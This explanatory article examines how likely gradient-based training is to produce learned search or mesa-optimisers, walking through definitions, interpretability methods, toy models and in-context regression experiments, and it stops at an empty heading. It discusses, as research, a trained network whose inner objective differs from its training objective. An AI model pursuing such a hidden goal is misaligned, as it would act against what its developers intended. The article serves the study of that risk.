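# How likely gradient-based training is to produce general-purpose search by accident

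## What it means for a trained network to search

Search, in artificial intelligence, is a computation that considers possible actions, plans or solutions and selects among them by how well they meet a goal. Chess engines and route planners run search algorithms that programmers wrote, but nobody writes the algorithm that a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, ends up running. Training adjusts the network until its outputs score well, and in principle this could produce a network that searches. AI safety researchers disagree about how likely this is and how general such a search would be. They care because any search needs a standard for comparing options, and in this case no human would have written that standard.

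### Why nobody chooses the algorithm

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the squares of a board or the words of a text, passes them through a fixed series of layers that multiply and add them, and outputs an answer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The numbers that the layers multiply by are the network's weights. Large models have billions of weights, which are random before training, so the untrained model's answers are meaningless.

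Take a small network that receives a tic-tac-toe board and returns a probability for each of the nine squares. Its trainers feed in a position where the right move is the centre. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's answer was, and a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right move. A probability of 0.20 on the centre gives a loss of 1.61. At 0.25 the loss would be 1.39, and at 1 it would be zero. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

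new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Gradient descent is this step repeated over a great many examples.

The loss depends only on the network's answers, so two sets of weights that give the same answers have the same loss, even if they use different algorithms. The programmer chooses the layers, the data and the loss, and the training steps determine the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly describes the company's models as learning their own strategies during training, which its researchers then have to work out from the outside.

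### Tic-tac-toe played two ways

Suppose the tic-tac-toe network has finished training and plays well. It could be doing at least two very different things.

The network could store heuristics, which are rules that map a type of situation to a response without weighing alternatives. For example, it could complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, and otherwise take the centre, a corner or a side, in that order of preference.

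Or it could run minimax, the textbook search algorithm for two-player games. Minimax tries every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends. It scores a finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then it works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. From an empty board there are 255,168 possible games, which a computer can easily search.

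Number the squares 1 to 9 from the top left. X has taken corner 1, O the centre, and X the opposite corner 9, and it is O's move. O has no line to complete or block, and the centre is taken, so the short list of rules yields a corner, say 3. X answers at 7, which blocks O's diagonal and opens two lines for X. O can block only one of them and loses. Minimax plays out at most 720 orders of filling the six empty squares, scores both corners −1 and all four sides 0, and picks a side square.

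A programmer can fix the rules by adding one about double threats. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 program used a longer list of such rules, which plays perfectly. A table with the right move for each of the 5,478 legal tic-tac-toe positions would also play perfectly, and someone who saw only the moves could not tell the table from the search.

Minimax and a fixed set of rules for playing tic-tac-toe behave differently when the goal changes. In one variant of the game, whoever gets three in a row loses. Swapping minimax's scores for a win and a loss is enough for it to play this variant perfectly from the first game. The fixed rules still lead a player to make three in a row, which now loses. Minimax is retargetable, meaning it can pursue a different goal when only the goal given to it changes.

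### Competing definitions

Most of the vocabulary of this debate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches possible weights for ones with a low loss. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, gradient descent is the base optimiser and the network is the mesa-optimiser. Plainer names are the outer loop, for whatever process shapes the model, and the inner optimiser, for a trained model that itself runs a search or learning process. The inner optimiser chooses between options using its inner objective, which may differ from the training objective. In one of the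 paper's examples, every door in the training mazes is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things score equally well in those mazes, but not in a maze with blue doors.

The definition is about internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot satisfy it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimised it to do so, but the cap itself runs no algorithm.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned Evan Hubinger about this choice in 2021. Filan pointed out that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and that researchers know little about the insides of networks, so a behavioural definition ought to make prediction easier. Hubinger replied that a network with an internal objective and one with a pile of heuristics can act identically on every training example and then differently on new ones, so behaviour in training can't show which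 one training has produced. He said that biases in the training process decide between them, and that these biases act on internals, such as how simple an algorithm is or how easily training finds it. His reply seems right for the question of what training produces, but it means that good performance alone can't show whether a network searches.

Two later definitions differ on whether search requires evaluating multiple candidates. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that he understood search as a process that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well. He argued that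 enumerating options is one way to do that, but a wildly inefficient one. Another commenter complained that this definition would include lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. Wentworth replied that it excludes any method specific to a small number of problems.

Three procedures show how much hangs on the choice.

- A* (pronounced "A star") finds routes. It keeps a list of partial routes and gives each one a sum: the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight line to the destination. It extends the route with the lowest sum and repeats until one arrives.
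- A thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial and switches the heating on or off.
- Gauss-Jordan elimination solves systems of linear equations by adding and subtracting them until each unknown stands alone. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, it adds the two to get 2x = 6, so x is 3 and y is 2. At no point does it try out a value.

| Procedure | Internal search scored by an explicit objective | Takes a goal from a broad class, returns a plan | Evaluates many candidates |
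|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax for tic-tac-toe | Yes | No, it handles one game | Yes |
| A* | Yes | Yes, for any two points on any map | Yes |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | Yes, if linear systems are a broad enough class | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| A person planning a trip | Yes | Yes | Barely |

Vendrov offered Gauss-Jordan elimination as a counter-example, because it fits Wentworth's description of search but seemed to Vendrov a strange thing to call a search. Wentworth was content to treat "search" and a narrow sense of "optimisation" as near synonyms.

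The last row matters more. People solving a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and they may look at a few dozen complete options at most. Wentworth took this as the central case of general search, while Vendrov called it "not very search-like". Wentworth expects trained networks to search and Vendrov doubts it, but their disagreement is partly about the word "search", because a network could plan for almost any goal it receives while evaluating very few candidates. They also disagree on substance, because Vendrov's doubts rest on how much computation it takes to evaluate candidates, and a planner that evaluates few of them largely avoids that computation.

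Search is any computation, such as minimax, that considers options and selects among them by how well they meet a goal. General-purpose search is search that accepts any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it.

### From heuristics to a fixed goal

There are several intermediate cases between a network that applies a stored rule and one that plans toward a goal of its own. Most of the confusion about evidence comes from overlooking some of these cases, which a five-step scale makes explicit.

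1. **Heuristics.** The network maps situations to responses. The tic-tac-toe rules above belong here, and so would an enormous and subtle collection of such rules.
2. **Look-ahead.** The network represents likely future states or moves and uses them to choose the present one. It may follow a single line of play and compare it with nothing.
3. **Search for one kind of task.** The network considers several options and picks by result, within one domain, as minimax does.
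4. **General-purpose search.** The same machinery accepts goals of many kinds and returns plans for them.
5. **General-purpose search serving a fixed inner objective.** The goal comes from the weights and stays the same from one situation to the next, whatever the input asks for.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argue that a chess network looks ahead, meaning that it represents its own future moves and relies on them. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, so their result leaves open whether it searches. Evidence of search would not establish general-purpose search either, because a network that compared lines in chess might have the aim of checkmate built into every part of the process, with no way to substitute a different goal.

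The last two steps differ in whether the goal persists. A general-purpose planner can take its goal from each request and keep nothing once the request is finished, just as A* can search for a path to any destination it is given. Many of the worries about AI concern the last step. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

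### What "by accident" excludes

Some systems search because their designers built the search in. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, a neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A separate tree search, in ordinary code, uses the network to examine tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move. DeepMind's engineers wrote that search, so it is not evidence of what training produces. The same is true of TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues mention as an optimiser by design. Its builders put a tree search inside the network's own calculation, and training set only the parameters.

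Accidental search is search that appears in a network's weights without the designers having specified it, even if they expected or wanted it. To look for it in a system with built-in search, researchers have to remove the built-in search. Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. They discarded the tree search and kept only the network that proposes moves, which takes one position as input and produces its output in one forward pass. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

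AlphaZero's network is hard to classify even without the tree search, because it is trained to imitate the choices that the search makes. Vendrov expected that the network alone does no search but was unsure, and acknowledged that a network trained on the results of a search might go wrong in similar ways.

### Looking inside

A good enough lookup table can behave the same way as a search, so the evidence has to come from the network's internal activity, the numbers that pass between layers during a forward pass. Researchers examine these numbers in two main ways.

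A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. To test whether a game-playing network looks ahead, researchers record its activity over thousands of positions and train a probe to predict the move two turns later from that activity. If the probe succeeds on positions it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about that later move.

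A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers and computes three internal values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output copies the second value and multiplies the other two by zero. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first internal value, even though that value has no effect on the output.

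Probes can mislead in other ways. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance even though the model does no planning. A probe may also detect something correlated with its target instead of the target itself. For example, *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, notes that a probe for "king safety" in a chess network might be tracking the number of pieces on the board. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sensibly concludes that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses.

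Researchers test the hypotheses by intervening on the network. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means deleting a component or setting it to zero to see what breaks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) applies it to a small language model that closes quoted text in computer code with the matching quotation mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers deleted everything except a handful of connections, and it failed when they deleted only those connections, so the handful was both sufficient and necessary for the task.

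Activation patching, a more delicate method, replaces part of the network's internal activity with activity from another input and leaves the rest alone. If the output shifts towards the answer for the other input, the patched part carries information that the network uses. What the experiment can detect depends on the choice of the other input. To study look-ahead, Jenner and colleagues changed one small detail in chess positions and kept the changes that altered the network's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network. Shallow rules tend to miss such details.

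The two methods can give conflicting results for the same network. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and examined the internal activity at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A probe there could read information about the coming rhyme in all three model families they tested, and more clearly in larger models. They then patched in the activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, at the most responsive layer, the second line switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it almost never did. Those models held the information at the line break but did not use it there. They drew instead on the first line's rhyme word as they wrote.

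Interventions have weaknesses too. The result can depend on whether the deleted activity is replaced with zeros, an average, or values from another input. A patch can also change behaviour by activating a pathway that is normally inactive, a finding by Makelov and colleagues that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites. In a search, one part proposes options, another scores them and another selects one, and showing that each part matters does not show that they are connected. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, find that patching one place at a time generally cannot test such a connection. In 171 of their 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they were looking for was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both places together.

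Failure to find search is also weak evidence that a network doesn't search. An experimenter has to guess what form the options would take, and a network might never represent a whole plan. It might work on constraints instead, like a chess player who first looks for threats that every good plan must answer. *Searching for Search* warns that a probe trained to find candidate moves could miss this. The negative result would then be evidence only against candidates in the form the probe could detect.

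## Why varied tasks favour working out answers at run time

Stored rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a network that plays nothing else gains nothing by searching. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to become more useful as tasks become more varied. Training has to find a heuristic in advance that works in every situation it covers, while a search only has to find a good action for the current situation, even if nothing like it came up in training. They turned this idea into a small model of how training would divide its effort between heuristics and search.

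### A budget of bits

The model measures optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the set of options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training supplies P bits, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment consists of N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy.

Training can spend its bits in two ways. It can tune the network's responses to particular instances, but tuning for one instance does nothing for the others, so each instance gets only a 1/N share. Or it can install a search that does x bits of optimisation at run time, all of it on whichever instance the network faces. Installing that search costs f(x) bits. The optimisation that benefits any one instance is then

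total = (P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible, with f(x) no greater than P. Raising x slightly increases the second term at a rate of 1 and shrinks the first at a rate of f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the cost of the next bit of search. If each bit of search costs more than the one before, the total peaks where the two rates are equal:

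f′(x) = N

Improving every instance by one bit through tuning takes N bits of training. Search is the better use of training as long as its next bit of improvement takes fewer than N bits.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x squared. The next bit of search then uses 2x of P, so the best x is N/2 until N reaches 200, when f(x) equals P.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Cost of the search | Tuning per instance | Total | Total without search |
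|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, adding search improves on tuning alone by only 0.25%. With 100 instances, the improvement is 25%. With 1,000 instances, the formula gives an optimum of 500 bits of search, which would require a training budget of 250,000. The actual budget is enough for only 100 bits, but putting all of it into search still gives a result ten times better than tuning alone. From 200 instances upward, the whole budget goes to search, leaving none for tuning.

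Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution. Natural selection directly tuned the responses of organisms such as plants, and these had to stay simple because selection was spread over so many situations. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimising themselves. The researchers also use the model to suggest training many narrow AI systems instead of one broad one if the aim is to avoid inner optimisers.

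### How much the assumptions matter

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and two of them carry most of the result.

One is that the instances share nothing. Real tasks share a great deal, and it takes surprisingly little sharing to undo the effect. Let s be the fraction of tuning that helps in every instance at once. The total becomes

total = (P − f(x)) × (s + (1 − s)/N) + x

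which is the original model with a smaller number of instances, 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), in place of N. If a tenth of the tuning carries over, 1,000 instances count as about 10, and the best x drops from 100 to 5. Even an unlimited number of instances would count as only 10.

This weakens the model less than it seems to, because the network eventually runs out of shared lessons to learn. In chess, for example, it can learn early not to leave its queen where a pawn can take it, which helps in almost every position. What it still has to learn is increasingly specific to each position, so s falls and the effective number of instances rises. The model may therefore describe the later stages of training better than the early ones. It is also unclear whether N should count chess as one task or count each position as a separate task, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes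 N vague.

The second assumption is that f does not depend on N. "Risks from Learned Optimization" justifies this on the grounds that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment, though it grants that the independence won't be complete. The assumption seems right for the search procedure itself, since minimax runs the same way in any two-player game. But a search also has to predict what each option leads to and score the result, and training may have to develop those parts separately for each kind of instance. In the extreme case, f grows in proportion to N. If f(x) = N × x²/100, which matches the earlier f at N = 100, the best x is 50 for both 10 and 100 instances, and at 1,000 instances training has only enough optimisation power to reach an x of about 32. Search still beats tuning alone, but more varied tasks no longer increase the best amount of search.

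The result also depends on the shape of f. When f is x squared, the first few bits of search take up almost no space, but a half-built search might be useless. If any search at all requires an additional 3,000 bits, not searching is best at both 10 and 100 instances. At 1,000 instances search is still far better, with a total of about 84, compared with 10 without it. So the model gives a decent reason to expect that enough variety favours run-time optimisation, but we can't use it to work out how much variety is enough.

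### An experiment with regression tasks

Researchers can't measure P or f directly in a real network, but they can vary the number of training tasks and see what kind of solution training produces. The closest such experiment concerns in-context learning, which means improving at a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. For instance, a language model given three English words with their French translations will often translate a fourth in the same format. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning in small transformers, the network design that most language models use, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

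The tasks were linear regressions. In the simplest version, a task is a hidden slope, and each output is the slope times the input plus random noise. The network receives a few inputs with their outputs, then has to predict the output for a new input. Suppose the hidden slope is 2, the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the new input is 3. The right answer is 6, and there are two ways to find it.

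- **Memorising.** The network keeps the slopes it met in training, checks how well each one fits the examples, and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit better. If the only slopes in training were 1 and −1, nearly all the weight goes to 1, and the prediction is 3.
- **Ridge regression.** The network computes the slope afresh. It multiplies each input by its output, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs plus the variance of the noise. With a variance of 0.25 this is (2 + 8)/(1 + 4 + 0.25), or about 1.90, and the prediction is 5.7.

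Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of tasks at random, trained a transformer on those alone, and then tested it on those tasks and on new ones. Each input was a list of eight numbers, each task was a list of eight slopes, and the network received up to 16 examples. Memorising the training tasks is the best possible strategy on those tasks, while ridge regression is the best on new tasks from the same source.

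With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, performing excellently on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Just below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), training on more examples from the same tasks moved the network away from ridge regression, while above the threshold it moved the network closer. Above the threshold, the network also solved new tasks about as well as possible, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

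The threshold was low compared with the space of possible tasks. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of slopes per task from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. The number of tasks a memorising network would need to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of slopes. If something similar holds for richer tasks, training on a tiny fraction of the possible tasks can produce a procedure that handles the rest. Raventós and colleagues hoped this would be true of language, but noted that nobody knows how to divide text into tasks and count them.

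The experiment agrees with the main claim of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, that more varied tasks move work from training to run time. But in the toy model a larger budget P never reduces the amount of search, whereas in the experiment more training below the threshold reduced reliance on the run-time solution. This is probably because the toy model adds tuning and search together, while a memorised answer and a computed one compete to determine the same prediction.

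The experiment also suggests that tasks favour a run-time solution when their answers differ but the same method can find them, not when they share nothing. Every task here was a linear rule with the same number of inputs, and that common structure let a single procedure solve them all. No general method could solve a set of tasks with nothing in common.

### Loss against complexity

The result leaves a puzzle, because memorising gives the lower training loss and training is supposed to lower the loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade between a strategy's loss and its complexity. They treat the trained network as a mixture of the memorising predictor and a generalising one, such as ridge regression, and give a formula for the odds between them:

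log-odds of memorising = γ × n^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

n is the number of training steps, α and γ describe how quickly the evidence from training accumulates, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. When the log-odds are 0, the network's prediction is an even blend of the two predictors. When they are 2, the memorising predictor gets 88% of the weight. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary compression software and taking the size of the smallest file.

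A memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while that of the generalising predictor stays the same. Its loss advantage also shrinks, because a long enough list of tasks starts to resemble the whole range they came from. At the start of training n is small, so the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor. With few tasks, the loss term soon overtakes it. With many tasks this takes much longer, since the number of steps needed is proportional to

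(extra complexity / loss advantage)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling that ratio would quadruple the number of steps. An ordinary training run on varied tasks would end long before memorising caught up.

The formula fits very well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on linear regression, on guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, and on a classification task, fitting only its three free parameters in each setting. For regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average. They also found that wider networks memorise more, and the formula reproduces this with a weaker penalty on complexity. This matches a result from Raventós and colleagues that would otherwise seem odd, in which a smaller transformer switched to solving new tasks at a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

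Raventós and colleagues reported that, at high task diversity, more training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues instead observed a slow drift back towards memorising, which suggests that the general solution can fade with enough training.

Their account explains why variety matters more convincingly than the toy model does, because it links the difficulty of storing answers to how many there are. But the researchers chose the two candidate strategies themselves, and compressed file size is only a stand-in for how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. The account also predicts outputs without examining the weights, so it can't show what calculation produces them.

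Both accounts treat all tasks as equally common, which is never true of real data. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that chooses between a stored predictor and a context-based one for each input. The stored predictor's error falls as an item recurs in training. With ten possible labels, the main term in its excess loss is about 1.0 after 10 sightings and 0.03 after 1,000. The context-based predictor's error depends instead on how many of the examples in the prompt are irrelevant. A single network can therefore store answers for common items and use the context for rare ones. Transformers trained on artificial data and on handwritten characters followed this pattern. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to memorise certain facts, it became less able to learn from its prompt.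 On this view, how strongly training favours working out answers at run time depends on how much of the data is both rare and predictable from context, and the number of tasks is only a rough guide to that.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A transformer that solves new regression tasks must run some procedure that extracts the rule from the examples in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) claims that this procedure is a version of gradient descent. If so, training has produced a second learning algorithm, which fits a small model to those examples during a single forward pass.

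The claim depends on how attention works. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, but here it is one example. An attention layer multiplies each token's list by learned matrices to get a key, a query and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the key of every other token to get relevance scores. It then adds the values, weighted by those scores, to the token's list. Standard transformers first pass the scores through softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. Linear attention leaves this step out.

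The simplest construction needs one layer of linear attention. Each token is a pair (input, output), and the new input comes with a zero where its output should be. The earlier prompt becomes (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). The matrices do the following:

1. The key and the query both copy the input.
2. The value copies the output and flips its sign.
3. The layer multiplies the sum by η/N, where η is a learning rate and N is now the number of examples. With η = 0.2 and two examples, the factor is 0.1.

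For the token (3, 0), the first example contributes 3 × 1 × (−2) = −6 and the second contributes 3 × 2 × (−4) = −24. These add up to −30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives −3. Flipping the sign gives a prediction of 3.

One step of ordinary gradient descent on the slope, starting from zero, gives the same prediction as the layer. The loss is half the average squared error on the two examples, so its gradient at zero is −(2 + 8)/2 = −5. A step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the slope to 1, which gives a prediction of 3 for an input of 3. The two predictions match for any examples, because both equal (η/N) times the new input times the sum of each example's input times its output.

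The layer also updates the two examples, to (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their second entries are now the errors that remain with a slope of 1. A second identical layer uses these errors to move the prediction to 4.5, where a second gradient step would put it, and a third layer moves it to 5.25. The layers improve the prediction by revising the examples. The transformer's weights never change, and it never stores the slope as a number.

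A construction only shows that such weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces them by training a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones so closely that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. The layer also made errors similar to those of gradient descent when the inputs were larger than any in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up convergence. The agreement was weaker with softmax and the other standard parts of a transformer.

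The one-layer result is the cleanest but also the least surprising. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step. Training found the best solution in a very small space of solutions. The same result would be more informative in a network that could implement many other solutions.

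Another weakness is that von Oswald and colleagues trained these networks specifically to solve regressions from examples, so the task required a learning algorithm. A follow-up, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used next-token prediction, the objective also used to train language models, on sequences from simple simulated physical systems. One-layer networks again implemented a gradient step almost exactly. In full seven-layer transformers, probes predicted the next point more accurately from later layers and with longer inputs, as they should if each layer improves an internal model. As inputs got longer, the error of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell much as it did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The trained networks could also do some regression from examples, which they had not been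 trained on, although not optimally.

This is better evidence of an accidental inner learner, since nobody deliberately trained for one. But predicting each sequence well required working out its rule, so the pressure towards within-input learning was still far stronger, and less mixed with other pressures, than in ordinary text.

### Whether language models do this

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The first is that, for a given task, there are transformer weights that carry out gradient descent. The second is that real language models learn in context by gradient descent, with whatever weights training on text produces. They argue that the constructions and the small trained models support only the first claim.

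Several of their objections concern the weights. In the published construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, but the real matrices are much less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, with no explanation of how a model would know that number. In GPT-J, an open language model, the ability to learn from examples stayed about the same during a stretch of training while the weights kept changing, so it can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

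The sparsity objection is weaker than the figure suggests. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that their construction is not unique, because only certain products of the matrices have to match. Two dense matrices can have a sparse product, so counting zeros in each matrix separately does not show whether the objection holds.

Shen and colleagues' argument about the order of examples is harder to answer. Gradient descent on a batch of examples uses the average error, so shuffling the examples makes no difference. Language models, however, are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, which Shen and colleagues confirmed by giving LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders. They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples and found that the two changed the model's outputs differently. These results rule out an exact equivalence between in-context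 learning and ordinary batch gradient descent, but in-context learning could still be an order-sensitive process with some gradient-like steps. Shen and colleagues themselves call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

A rival explanation is the induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds an earlier passage resembling the present one and copies what came next. Von Oswald and colleagues found that its first half, which ties neighbouring tokens together, also appears in their trained networks as the step that pairs inputs with outputs, but the second half differs. Copying from the most similar example works badly when inputs have many dimensions, a problem that fitting a rule avoids, and their transformers behaved more like models that fit a rule. Language offers many more chances to copy than simulated physics does, so the balance between copying and rule-fitting could easily be different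 there.

The question was still open in 2026. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extended the gradient-descent account to softmax attention and classification, which are closer to what language models do, but only in one-layer networks on artificial data. *Context Collapse* (2026) treats the mechanism of in-context learning as a central question and lists gradient descent among the theoretical perspectives on it. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes in-context learning as one of several phenomena in large models that are hard to explain with a single theory. In November, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) described a signal inside language models that marks whether the prompt holds a memory worth reading. This resembles the choice between stored and context-based answers in Chan and colleagues' work, but the signal concerns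 whether a model consults its context, not which algorithm it then applies.

### A learner is not a planner

If the gradient-descent account also held for large language models, the learned procedure would count as an inner optimiser, and von Oswald and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. It would still be far from general-purpose search, because fitting a regression in context is learning within a narrow family of rules. The procedure does not propose actions or predict their consequences.

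It is also not retargetable. Different examples in the prompt lead to a different slope, but the inner objective is always to reduce the squared error on those examples. That objective is built into how the layers multiply and add, so the prompt cannot supply another one. Even calling it "search" is a stretch, because gradient descent improves a single candidate step by step, and a network could also reach the ridge solution by elimination, as in Gauss-Jordan, without trying out any candidates. Raventós and colleagues measured behaviour like that of ridge regression, which either method could produce.

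The experiments therefore support one half of the diversity argument. Enough variety can push training from storing answers to producing a procedure that works out new ones, even when the training tasks fall well short of covering every case. Whether that procedure is a planner depends on the tasks. A fixed formula can solve regression, so training on it does not favour a procedure that weighs options against a goal. A comparable experiment on planning would train networks on varying numbers of goals and then test them on new goals.

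### Inner optimisation by design

In a follow-up paper, von Oswald and colleagues built an inner optimiser into the network instead of relying on training to find one. Their "mesa-layer" solves the regression on the input directly, rather than approaching the answer over many layers. They reasoned that if trained transformers were already approximating this solution, a layer that computes it exactly should help. On their artificial sequences, a two-layer network with one mesa-layer did better than any other model they tried, including seven-layer transformers.

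von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, scaled the idea up to language models with as many as a billion parameters. At every token, each mesa-layer finds the linear rule that best fits everything in the input so far, with older tokens counting for less. It uses a standard iterative solver, which can take more steps on harder inputs. MesaNet predicted held-out text better than transformers and several other designs built on the same backbone, although transformers remained better at recalling details from the context. The price is more computation at run time, roughly in proportion to the number of solver steps. A related design, DeltaNet, takes just one gradient step per token.

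Engineers built these solvers in, as they did AlphaZero's tree search, but the solvers could still affect what training produces by accident. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hard-coded optimisation might reduce the benefit of a learned version, since the network would already have what it needs. This is plausible for regression. But a regression solver would be little help to a network that has to plan, so any pressure from varied tasks towards learned planning would remain.

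## Compact programs against the cost of running them

Varied tasks are one reason to expect training to produce search. Hubinger and colleagues gave another, which can apply even to a single task. Some tasks need a very complex policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). Training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data, which is called simplicity bias. A search procedure can be a short description of a complex policy, because it stores a method for working out the answers instead of the answers themselves. All else being equal, simplicity bias should therefore push training towards search.

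How likely training is to produce search by accident depends largely on what "simple" means. A short program can take a very long time to run, but a network can run only a limited number of steps.

### One maze, two programs

Suppose a network trains on a single maze of about a million squares and has to output the route from start to finish. The route passes 10,000 junctions and goes left or right at each. A list of the turns takes one bit per junction, or 10,000 bits. A path-finding program could mark every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the finish, and then trace the route back. The program might take 300 bytes, or 2,400 bits, about a quarter of the length of the list. If the route had fewer than 2,400 junctions, the list would be shorter.

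Hubinger and colleagues use a maze like this to argue that strong enough pressure for short descriptions could produce a general path-finder, able to solve mazes it had never seen, without any variety in the training tasks. They add that compression only works if the task has some structure, so it would not work for a classifier trained on random noise. Chess, Go and shogi have vast numbers of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them.

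Counting steps instead of bits reverses the comparison. Reading out the list takes 10,000 steps, while the path-finder may have to visit most of the million squares. A network can mark many squares at once, but if each layer extends the marks by one square, this route needs more than 10,000 layers. Large language models have around a hundred. Faster parallel methods exist, but they need much more memory.

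### Vendrov's objection

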